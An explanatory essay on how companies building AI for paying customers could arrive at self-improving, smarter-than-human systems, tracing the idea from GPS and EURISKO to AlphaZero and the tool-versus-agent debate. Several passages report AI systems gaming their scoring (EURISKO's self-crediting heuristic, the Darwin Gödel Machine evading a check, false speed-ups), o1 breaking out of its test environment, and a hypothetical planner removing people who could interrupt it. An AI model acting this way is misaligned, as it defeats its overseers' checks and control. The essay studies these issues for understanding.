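# How companies building AI to solve problems could arrive at self-improving, smarter-than-human systems

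## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Companies develop artificial intelligence (AI) because customers pay for it to do particular jobs, such as writing software, answering queries or laying out the circuits of a chip. Some researchers, and some of the companies themselves, think that the same investment could lead much further: to systems that take over the work of developing AI and end up better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The argument has four links:

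1. Companies fund AI that solves problems customers will pay for.
2. The methods or models that solve those problems become general, so that they also handle work nobody built them for.
3. Developers put these systems to work on developing AI.
4. Better AI does better AI research, which yields better AI, and the loop carries the systems past human ability.

Software gives the clearest example of how the links could join. Suppose a bank pays for a model that repairs faults in its programs. The developer finds it cheaper to train one model that repairs anybody's programs than to train one for each bank. The developer's own training programs are software too, so its engineers use the model on them, and the next model comes out sooner, or better, even though nobody set out to build a machine that improves itself. The mathematician I. J. Good argued for the last link in 1965, and the first three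 concern who would fund the work that leads to it.

### The basic terms

Training means automatically adjusting the numbers inside a program, many times over, until its outputs fit a set of examples. A phone keyboard, for instance, learned to suggest the next word from text that other people wrote. Compute is the amount of computation available for training, experiments and running the finished model. A new laptop can convert a video in minutes when an old one would take all night, because it can do more computation in the same time.

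Narrow AI is built or trained for one kind of task, such as filtering spam. General AI can do most kinds of intellectual work, including work it was not specifically built for. A chatbot that can explain a tax form, plan a week's meals and find the mistake in a spreadsheet has some of this breadth, though it may not meet the full definition. Superintelligence is AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, with the kind of lead that a chess program on a phone already has over the world champion at chess.

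Developers can also keep training an existing model. Fine-tuning is further training that fits the model to a task or a way of behaving. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on old discharge letters so that it writes new ones in the house style. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that score well become more likely. A program can learn a video game this way by playing it thousands of times. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting and reacting to results by itself. A chatbot asked about trains to Edinburgh lists them, while an agent buys the ticket, and if the nine o'clock sells out during the purchase, it tries the ten o'clock.

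### From paid problems to general systems

The first step in the argument fails if the money runs out. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* put the cost of developing the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds, with hundreds of millions or even billions expected soon. These costs have to be covered by customers, or by investors who expect customers to come later. If cheap narrow tools did the paid work well enough, there would be little reason to fund anything broader.

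The same paper describes an arrangement that works against that outcome, in which a few well-resourced organisations build the best models and a larger number of smaller firms build products on top of them for specific markets. A product that looks narrow to the buyer, such as a tool for drafting leases, may run on a general model, and part of what the buyer pays then goes towards that model.

Breadth also has a technical cause. Models trained only to predict the next word in very varied text acquire sophisticated abilities that their developers did not build in one by one. The forum essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* divides the history of AI along these lines. In an early period, developers trained a system on a specific dataset or wrote the code for a specific task by hand. From 2019 to 2023, new abilities appeared without developers intending them.

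Developers have since gone back to teaching particular jobs, on a much larger scale. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the newsletter writer invertedpassion (2026) gives the example of cross-border leveraged buyouts, in which a foreign company is bought largely with borrowed money. A supplier hires someone who does such deals for a living to design a simulated workplace, with company documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. The AI developer buys this workplace, along with thousands of others, for its models to practise in by reinforcement learning.

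A model trained on ten thousand such jobs may have only a very large number of narrow skills, not general ability. If those skills do not carry over to jobs for which nobody wrote a practice environment, link two fails. invertedpassion expects even the eventual superintelligence to be "jagged", meaning much stronger at some things than at others.

A break there might matter less than it seems, though, because link three requires a system to be good at AI research, and it could be that while remaining mediocre at many other things. The essay on slow takeoff predicts roughly this order, with the best engineers drifting toward work on abilities that make further AI research easier, and teachers and novelists feeling the change later and more abruptly.

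### What it would mean to automate AI research

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, asked eight AI researchers about their daily work. They described a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. They could think up a hypothesis quickly but took longer to implement it, and both steps were crucial.

Two years later the organisation tried to list the work in full. Economists who study automation normally use a US database of about 1,000 occupations, but the entry closest to AI researcher lists tasks like "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which are too vague to use for tracking. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) replaces that entry with more than sixty tasks in six phases. The descriptions in the table follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration*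 (2026), which uses the scheme to sort the work of the company's own agents. The example, a project to make a model better at reading contracts, is invented.

| Phase | What it covers | In the contracts project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Give the project a share of this month's compute |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Propose training on pairs of clauses that conflict |
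| Build | Code and datasets | Collect the clauses and write the training program |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving the model to users | Start the training, watch for faults, restart after a machine fails |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Check whether the gain is real or the test questions had leaked into the training data |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Tell the team behind the main model whether to adopt the change |

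With a list like this, "automating AI research" can be defined by how much of each task AI does. Epoch AI rates the tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person still leads the work and reviews all of it. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, redirects it as needed and approves the output. The raters call their scores quite subjective.

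Other definitions are looser. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. By that standard, a tool that completes an engineer's half-typed line of code qualifies if it speeds up the research. These differences in definition help explain why some observers see full automation coming while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

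The *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the terms of the table, AI does a good deal of Build and Run and some of Design, while Decide remains with people. The volume of machine work can obscure this division of labour. OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in August 2026, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

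Link three is most likely to break because of the work that people still have to do. Suppose AI does 80% of a project instantly and a person does the rest at the old pace. The project then goes five times as fast, and improving the automated part further won't speed it up. If 95% is automated, the limit is twenty times. OpenAI expects the same effect in its own laboratories, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. The 2024 interviews identified two more practical obstacles. Researchers may need close familiarity with implementation details, and running the agents may take too much compute.

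A list of human tasks could also understate AI progress. AI systems that exchange results directly do not need a memo summarizing the key takeaways, so some of the sixty tasks may never need automating. Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, and the list would miss that progress.

### Optimization and the loop

People speak of self-improving AI in connection with three different activities, and only one of them is the loop in link four.

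Often the AI is optimizing something outside itself, such as a delivery network or the shape of a turbine blade. Designing a good blade does not make the program any better at designing the next one.

In other cases the object is part of the AI's own system. The forum post *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* gives examples in which a computer can check the result quickly, including kernels, the short programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. It also mentions AlphaChip, an AI system that lays out Google's AI chips. Better chips benefit AI because models run faster or more cheaply on them. But AlphaChip itself stays the same, so a better chip does little for its next layout beyond saving some computing time.

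Recursive self-improvement requires that each round of improvement make the system better at carrying out the next. The pseudonymous technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, gives the example of a coding agent. If the agent fixes more bugs than before, it has become more capable. The improvement is recursive if the agent has rewritten its own tools and working methods, and this makes the next revision of its own code more efficient. The test is to remove the gain from one round and see whether the next round goes worse.

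Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) differ on how much of the loop must run without people. AISI reserves the term for the full automation of AI research. OpenAI calls that endpoint "full RSI", so the plain term can also cover a loop in which people still do part of the work. The wider usage is more convenient because a loop with people in it can already speed up AI research.

The loop can also yield smaller and smaller gains. Suppose a coding agent cuts the time it needs for its next self-revision by 20%, then by 10%, then by 5%, and the savings keep halving. Each round feeds the next, but the agent never gets below about 65% of the time it first needed. Link four requires runaway progress, so demonstrating recursion isn't enough to support it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers factors that might hold the loop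 back, including the compute that experiments consume and the time it takes to train each new system.

Checking is another weak point, because a loop improves whatever its tests measure. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the quality of those tests sets the limit on what current systems can achieve. One such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, got around a check meant to detect made-up results. Another, AIDE², produced speed-ups that turned out to be false.

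Informed people disagree widely about the overall effect. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, wrote in November that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year (Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Six weeks earlier, the futurist Ramez Naam had argued the sceptical case (Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). Experts at the CSET workshop did not agree on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. According to the workshop report, new data may not settle the question, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Even if the self-improvement loop failed, human researchers might still reach superintelligence, but later.

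### Intention and drift

Some companies say outright that they want to automate AI research. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. It adds that the benefits do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) counts OpenAI among many AI companies pursuing recursive self-improvement, and Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it.

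The four-link argument does not depend on any such plan. A sales team asks for a model that can handle longer jobs because customers want one. A researcher lets an agent watch an overnight training run so they can go home. OpenAI gives a small example. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents became good at fixing them, and one team stopped holding the sessions. That scheduling decision reflected a shift of some AI research work from people to machines.

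In practice the two motives are hard to separate, because one decision can serve both. The Information reports that the hope of automating research is one reason OpenAI has concentrated heavily on its models' coding ability. Customers also pay for coding, so we can't tell from the company's spending on it which motive was behind it. The difference matters most to anyone who wants to prevent the outcome. A company can cancel a plan to build a self-improving system, but if the system results from many sensible purchases and decisions to delegate work, there is no plan to cancel, and someone would have to notice their combined effect.

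## From business rule systems to company laboratories seeking general intelligence (1957–2017)

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they hoped would work on any problem a person could state precisely enough. It used means-ends analysis. The program compared the present situation with the goal, picked the most important difference and looked for an action that would remove it. If something blocked that action, the program made clearing the obstacle a new goal and worked on that first.

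The Tower of Hanoi puzzle suits this method. Three discs (small, medium and large) sit in a stack on the left-hand peg of three. The player has to rebuild the stack on the right-hand peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a disc on a smaller one. The most important difference between the current position and the goal is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move while the other two lie on top of it, so the program sets a new goal of getting those two onto the middle peg. But the small disc blocks the medium one, so the next goal is to move the small disc to the right-hand peg, which is a legal move. The program then works back through its postponed goals, moving the medium disc to the middle peg, the small disc on top of it, and the large disc to the right-hand peg. Three more moves bring the other two across.

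Somebody had to tell GPS which differences mattered most and which actions reduced them. That is easy for three discs, but most problems of realistic size have no such ordering, so the program had to try one possibility after another. With ten possible actions at each step, a solution twenty steps long is one of 10²⁰ sequences. A computer that checked a million of them a second could need about three million years.

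I. J. Good approached generality from the other end, and considered what would follow if somebody did build a machine that had it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
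4. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The second step is hard to deny, and the third follows from the definition. The fourth needs more support, because the gains might shrink from round to round, as they did for the coding agent in the previous section. Good also compared the machine with one person at a time, but designing computers takes large teams, so even a machine much better than the best engineer might be less capable than a whole company.

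Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and his argument did not involve customers. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected the work to require a better understanding of the brain, and much of his paper concerns how the brain stores memory and meaning.

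### What business bought instead

The first AI systems that companies bought in large numbers were expert systems, which were not designed to be general. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate piece of software, the inference engine, determines which rules apply to each case.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker in Massachusetts, had a problem that suited this approach. It let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of its machines were one of a kind. Staff called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and planned how to assemble the machine. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs. Then John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, which DEC renamed XCON. One of its rules was roughly: if the program is fitting modules into a box,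 the next module is a certain kind of terminal interface, and enough suitable slots are free, then check whether there is panel space for it.

According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the first version had about 250 rules, took about three months of one person's time, and could handle simple orders. By September 1979 it had 750 rules, because the special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In a formal test that autumn, it made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, on 50 orders. The examiners thought it would probably do better than human editors, whose attention sometimes lapsed.

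The program did worse in regular use. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some of these reports came from bad input or from confusion by the person filing them, but the program also lacked much of the knowledge it needed, because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

DEC kept adding rules to XCON. By 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It is usually estimated to have saved DEC $25 million a year, a figure that also appears in Time's late-1980s report *Technology*.

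The upkeep grew along with the program. In 1980, DEC set up a group of 12 people to maintain it. Polit, drawing on experience inside the company, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Soloway (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or about sixty a week. DEC was by then rewriting the whole system in a new language to make it easier to change. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) found in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast.

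Much of this effort went into keeping up with new products, so it added no new kind of ability. DEC built separate programs for related jobs. XSEL helped sales staff choose components with a customer, and XSITE helped prepare the room for the computer. The people who maintained XCON had no time for XSEL, so DEC had to train others. Other companies that liked expert systems also acquired more of them. Du Pont told Time that it had 200 in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990.

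The market for tools followed the same pattern. Several firms sold "shells", which were expert systems with an inference engine but no rules. A shell was the general part of the product, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, explains why it made a poor business. Most of the cost lay in extracting and writing down the knowledge of a particular field, so customers wanted systems that already contained it. With hand-written rules, a supplier saved little by building one system for everybody, so link two of the argument had no commercial incentive behind it.

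Investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985. The boom ended as buyers discovered that the systems could not learn and became unreliable at the limits of their knowledge. Senator adds that many automated only a small part of a professional's job. For instance, a program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time because they spend little of their day on diagnosis.

### EURISKO

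McDermott blamed the tangled state of XCON's rules partly on the field not knowing how to build programs that learn. Douglas Lenat, at Stanford University, was working on that problem. His 1976 program AM explored mathematics by making small changes to the code that defined mathematical concepts, then checking whether the results looked interesting. It chose what to try next using heuristics, or rules of thumb, which Lenat had written and the program could not change. After a promising start, it produced few good ideas.

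Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could alter the heuristics as well. At first, the kinds of change that had worked on mathematical concepts almost always made a useful heuristic useless, Lenat reported in his 1983 paper *EURISKO*. He thought AM had benefited from a lucky fit between mathematics and Lisp, its programming language, so that a small change to the code usually produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics had no such fit with Lisp. Lenat therefore designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, and small changes then began to produce meaningful heuristics.

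EURISKO worked in eight fields, one of which was the discovery of heuristics. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, describes some novel designs for three-dimensional electronic devices that came from EURISKO. The program's best-known success was in a naval war game called Traveller, in which players design a fleet within a fixed budget. Lenat entered EURISKO's fleets in the national tournament in 1981 and 1982 and won both times.

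It is harder to say how much of this the program did by itself. The journalist George Johnson describes Lenat encouraging the good conjectures from its nightly runs and weeding out mistakes. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first Traveller victory. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox note in a forum reference entry that outsiders could not examine the code until it became public after Lenat died in 2023. They still count EURISKO among the first recursively self-improving systems.

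If this was a self-improvement loop, it did not run for long. Lenat had stored the program's control code, which decides what to work on and when, in a form that EURISKO could rewrite, but every attempt to rewrite it introduced bugs. Scoring the heuristics also caused trouble. Lenat's team found that one new heuristic had reached almost the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers after other heuristics made valuable discoveries. The program also tended to exhaust the knowledge Lenat had put in, and in 1984 he turned to entering common-sense facts by hand in Cyc, a project that went on for decades. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that the AM program had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared.

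### Companies with a general aim

Over the next two decades, most of the field moved from hand-written rules to programs that learned from data, generally one task at a time. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London, planning to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. The company had no product to sell. Its early investors included Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who had all made fortunes in technology and were interested in the long-term future of AI.

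Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million, according to newspapers. The founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. Google had business reasons to want the researchers, since neural networks (programs made of many simple units, with connections that are adjusted during training) had recently transformed speech and image recognition. But Google let DeepMind keep its original aim and funded it. In 2017 DeepMind lost about £300 million on revenue of £54 million, which came from other parts of Google's parent company. Link one held here indirectly, because advertising revenue funded research into general intelligence.

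OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's work on AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and several researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. Donors pledged $1 billion and eventually gave about $130 million. Two laboratories now had general intelligence as their stated aim, and neither had adopted that aim by selling a narrow product and then broadening it.

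### One algorithm, many games

DeepMind started with video games, which a program can practice without limit at little expense and which score play automatically. Its program DQN (for "deep Q-network") learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. DQN's input was the picture on the screen and the score, and its developers gave it no information about which shapes were enemies or what the joystick did.

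DQN is a form of reinforcement learning. For each possible action, a neural network estimates the total score that the action will eventually lead to. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to discover what it would otherwise miss. It then adjusts its estimate for that action toward the points just scored plus 0.99 times the best estimate for the next screen. If hitting a ball brings no points now but leads to a screen where points are likely, the estimate for the hit rises. After many repetitions, the estimates for actions taken well before the reward rise too. DQN also stores its recent experience and trains on random samples from it, which keeps the network from focusing too much on what just happened.

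In February 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN on 49 games, using the same algorithm and settings for all of them. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games, and on 29 it reached at least 75% of the score of a professional human tester. It made no progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring any points. Random actions almost never manage that, so DQN had no score to learn from.

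The board game Go was a harder test of search. A player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts around 150 moves, so a program cannot check every line of play, the same problem that defeated GPS. AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. One network, trained first on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, suggested moves worth considering. Another estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to play every line to the end. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

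In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used the same algorithm to learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It learned without human games, starting from the rules and random play. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then a leading program, after four hours of training, though it trained on thousands of Google's specialised chips.

### Why self-play works, and where it stops

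AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. Given a position, its network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search uses those estimates to explore 800 possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network so that its move estimates are closer to the search's results and its forecast of the winner is closer to the actual outcome. In the next game, the search starts from better estimates and finds better moves, which give the network better training data. Training for chess took 44 million games.

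This loop is closed because no person has to add anything between rounds. It also passes the previous section's test of recursion, because without the gain from one round, the next would produce weaker games to learn from. But AlphaZero improved only at playing. DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning algorithm, and it did not change during training. Because AlphaZero never designed anything, it falls short of Good's loop, in which the machine must improve at designing machines.

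The loop also depends on two conditions that chess meets and most work does not. AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator, because its search depends on the exact position each move would lead to. It also needs a clear score, because a mistake about who won would teach the network the wrong lesson. Suppose a company used self-play to train a program to negotiate leases. The program could make offers to a copy of itself millions of times, but it would learn what works against that copy, which might be a poor guide to what a landlord would accept. People might also disagree about whether a given lease was good.

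*The Nature of Heuristics*, a 1981 paper from Lenat's project, had already drawn a similar boundary. It argued that a program can propose experiments in molecular biology but can't carry them out to see the results, whereas work in mathematics, programming and games can be done entirely inside the machine. Mathematics and programming matter much more to business than Go does, and later search systems such as AlphaEvolve would work on programs that a computer could score.

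Google found an early commercial use for DeepMind's skills in cooling its data centres, a task without a perfect simulator. These buildings house Google's computers and use a lot of electricity for cooling. DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a centre would run under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended settings within safe limits. In July 2016 the company reported that, in a live test, the system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The centre's total energy overhead, the energy used by everything except the computers, fell by 15%.

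The system gave advice on cooling, and one side in the dispute over tools and agents thought AI could be limited to giving advice. It had very little in common with AlphaGo beyond using neural networks, so nothing AlphaGo had learned from Go carried over to cooling. Even in games, DeepMind's methods were more general than the systems they produced. DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game, and AlphaZero was three trained systems, of which the one for chess could not play Go. Still, adding a field took far less work than it had at DEC, where engineers spent months questioning specialists about cabinets and cables. For a game with known rules, it now took some setup and a few hours or days of computation.

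## The dispute over whether AI tools stay tools (2012–2019)

People had disagreed since 2012 about whether much more capable AI could be limited to giving advice, like DeepMind's cooling system. That May, Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. The institute assumed that such an AI would act in the world to achieve a goal, so it studied how to give the AI a safe one. Karnofsky objected that hardly any software works that way.

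### Advice and action

His example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes for distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky called this a tool, and described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in one step:

1. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have.
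2. A tool then displays that action and its likely results, while an agent carries it out.

If the two steps are separate in the code, programmers can choose which version of step 2 to write. Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this. IBM's Watson, for example, answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could also display its top candidate answers with a score for each. He thought people should picture general AI as a tool by default.

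Suppose a company buys a tool that suggests code to its programmers. The tool starts out like the map, and the company then gives it more permissions.

| The tool may | What the company gains | What people no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest code | Less typing | Nothing, since a programmer reads each suggestion before using it |
| Run tests | The tool repairs faulty code before anyone spends time on it | The code, before it runs on a company machine |
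| Merge changes into the product | A fix written at midnight is in use by morning | The code, before customers depend on it |
| Start experiments | Answers nobody at the company has, such as which of forty designs runs fastest | Whether the question is worth the computing time |

Karnofsky had considered something close to the second row. Critics had told him that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that programmers could allow it a "pre-determined, safe set of simple actions", and could drop particular steps of human review once experience showed that the tool handled them properly. This advice is sensible, but a company following it could reach the bottom of the table, because experiments are also a way of gathering data.

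Karnofsky also wrote that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and then stop, leaving people with a better tool. He thought that anyone who built an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and that security measures were the remedy. But nobody in the example is reckless. At each stage, a manager removes a delay that seems to serve no purpose.

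### Answers that people cannot check

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, accepted that an advisory system might be the best design. But he denied that it was obviously best or that it would be simple to make safe.

To answer hard questions, a tool has to do more than list options and score each one. Even Google Maps can't check every route. For Rubik's Cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A planner that did better than these researchers would have to do original computer science and write its own code. It would share much of its internal machinery with an agent, even if it only displayed its results.

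People may also be unable to judge those results. A chess program's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading it that the protein will fold as predicted. The code tool can also produce work that is hard to judge, even before the company gives it any new permissions. A programmer can read a suggested line in seconds, but a suggested change to 300 files might take a week to understand. If the programmer approves it after ten minutes, the change has passed human review with very little actual checking.

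Designers who ask for better explanations also have to decide what counts as a good one. If they score the tool on how well things turn out, it could score well by making false statements that lead the user to do something useful. If they score it on the accuracy of its predictions, it could score well by making predictions that come true only because people believe them.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software naturally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory without asking, cars apply stability control by themselves, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the small part of software that communicates with them and overlook the rest. In most cases, asking a person takes too much effort or adds too little. But his examples are all narrow decisions that come too fast or too often for a person to handle. A change to a company's product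 can usually wait until morning, so the company can choose whether to keep its human reviewer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tool AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought it infeasible to write special software for every task in a modern economy, since some tasks would change before the software was finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would therefore be very valuable, he argued, and automating software development would be especially valuable. This is an early commercial argument for links two and three.

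Bostrom also warned that a tool might not remain one. A program that searches for a solution to a hard problem may first have to plan the search, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. A capable enough program might produce a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. He thought it could be better to build an agent on purpose, so that programmers could see what criteria governed its behaviour.

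The danger depends on what the program can do besides printing text. The code tool can't take over any computers while it only makes suggestions, but once it is allowed to start experiments, it can use some computers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a later example in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model must already have been able to run commands, so this is evidence about agents exceeding their limits more than about tools turning into agents.

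A forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes a less sinister way for the change to happen. A tool that looks for the best plan has to consider all its owner's resources, including itself. If the company asks its code tool how to release software faster, the best honest answer may be to let the tool merge changes. Managers would still have to agree, but they would have good reason to.

### Why a company would stop asking

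The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools because they learn better and get more done by not waiting for people.

The commercial half rests on the bottleneck described earlier, where the human overseer is the slow step. If the code tool writes a change in ten minutes and the change then waits four hours for a reviewer, making the tool twice as fast saves five minutes, while dropping the review saves four hours.

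Chess shows how a human partner can become less valuable. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let programs do most of the work and picked among their suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly won because a human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human players now mostly prepare opening moves.

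Reviewing an AI tool's work slows a business down, but it may be worth the wait. Suppose a review takes half an hour and a serious fault takes 100 hours to fix. If one change in 50 contains such a fault and the reviewer catches it, the review saves an average of two hours per change. If the tool improves until only one change in 1,000 is faulty, the review still takes half an hour but saves only six minutes on average. The company should then drop the review, unless some faults do far more damage, such as erasing customers' records. So the pressure to drop reviews grows as AI improves, but companies will feel it sooner in some jobs than in others. Gwern allows for this, naming regulation and the fear of rare disasters as reasons for delay.

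Companies may also misjudge when they have reached that point. People who oversee a reliable machine lose practice and begin to approve whatever it proposes. Gwern saw signs of this in the US drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots. Such a reviewer catches few errors, and the company could take the low count as proof that the tool rarely makes them.

The other half of the argument is that a tool can learn from fewer examples if it chooses them itself. For example, a program might fail on files above some unknown size between 0 and 1,000 megabytes, and the code tool has to find the limit to within one megabyte. It would need roughly a thousand tests at random sizes, but only ten if it could choose each size and always test the middle of the remaining range. For simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error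 of at most ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

A system that makes choices also encounters situations missing from its training data. Go programs trained only on human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the data had tried them. Self-play, which took AlphaGo beyond the level of its human examples, produces positions missing from those games.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except give its answer. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is a bad idea, and getting that data may involve serious mistakes.

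To support the learning half, Gwern counts several different things as agency: a network concentrating on part of an image, an algorithm picking its own training examples, and one program searching for a better design for another. None of these requires freedom to act on a customer's systems. A developer could let a model choose its own experiments during training, then freeze its weights and sell it as an adviser. In the example, the tool could learn most of what it needs by running tests on an isolated copy of the company's code, and permission to merge changes would teach it much less.

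The case is stronger when a system has to learn how people react. YouTube's recommendation system used to predict which video a user would watch next. Its developers replaced this with reinforcement learning that accounted for how a recommendation affected later viewing. A sealed copy of the software could not have supplied information about that effect. The lead developer called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

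GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, counts against the idea that a system must act to become capable, since it learned by predicting text in a fixed collection. But Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate agents. It had picked up some of the behaviour of the people who wrote its training text.

### Many services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could surpass people at every task without anyone building a single agent that improves itself. Companies would instead develop a growing range of services, each with a limited job. Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in *Book Review* (2019), pictured a version of Google Translate that outperforms every human translator and handles hundreds of languages and multilingual puns, but is still a translation app.

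One of the services would be the development of new services, and this is how Drexler gets to rapid improvement:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate or speed up any human task, a bit at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore speed up all of AI research.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Drexler adopts as a hypothesis. If it holds, one system might search for better training methods while others design chips or test new models. Each could stay fixed until its developers released a new version. The process would still be recursive and have the feedback of Good's intelligence explosion, but it would not need his single ultraintelligent machine.

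Drexler thought companies had little reason to want a self-modifying agent. Before they could build one, they would need systems that were very good at AI development, and they could use those systems to develop their products straight away. Customers would get software that developers had tested before release, including agents with limited tasks. Drexler said in a talk at EA Global (2018) that agents "are products".

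Under this arrangement, the company in the example could buy separate services to write code, test it, review it and plan experiments. A rival supplier might provide the reviewer, so changes could pass an independent check and go into the product without human approval. For larger decisions, the experiment planner would give managers a list of options.

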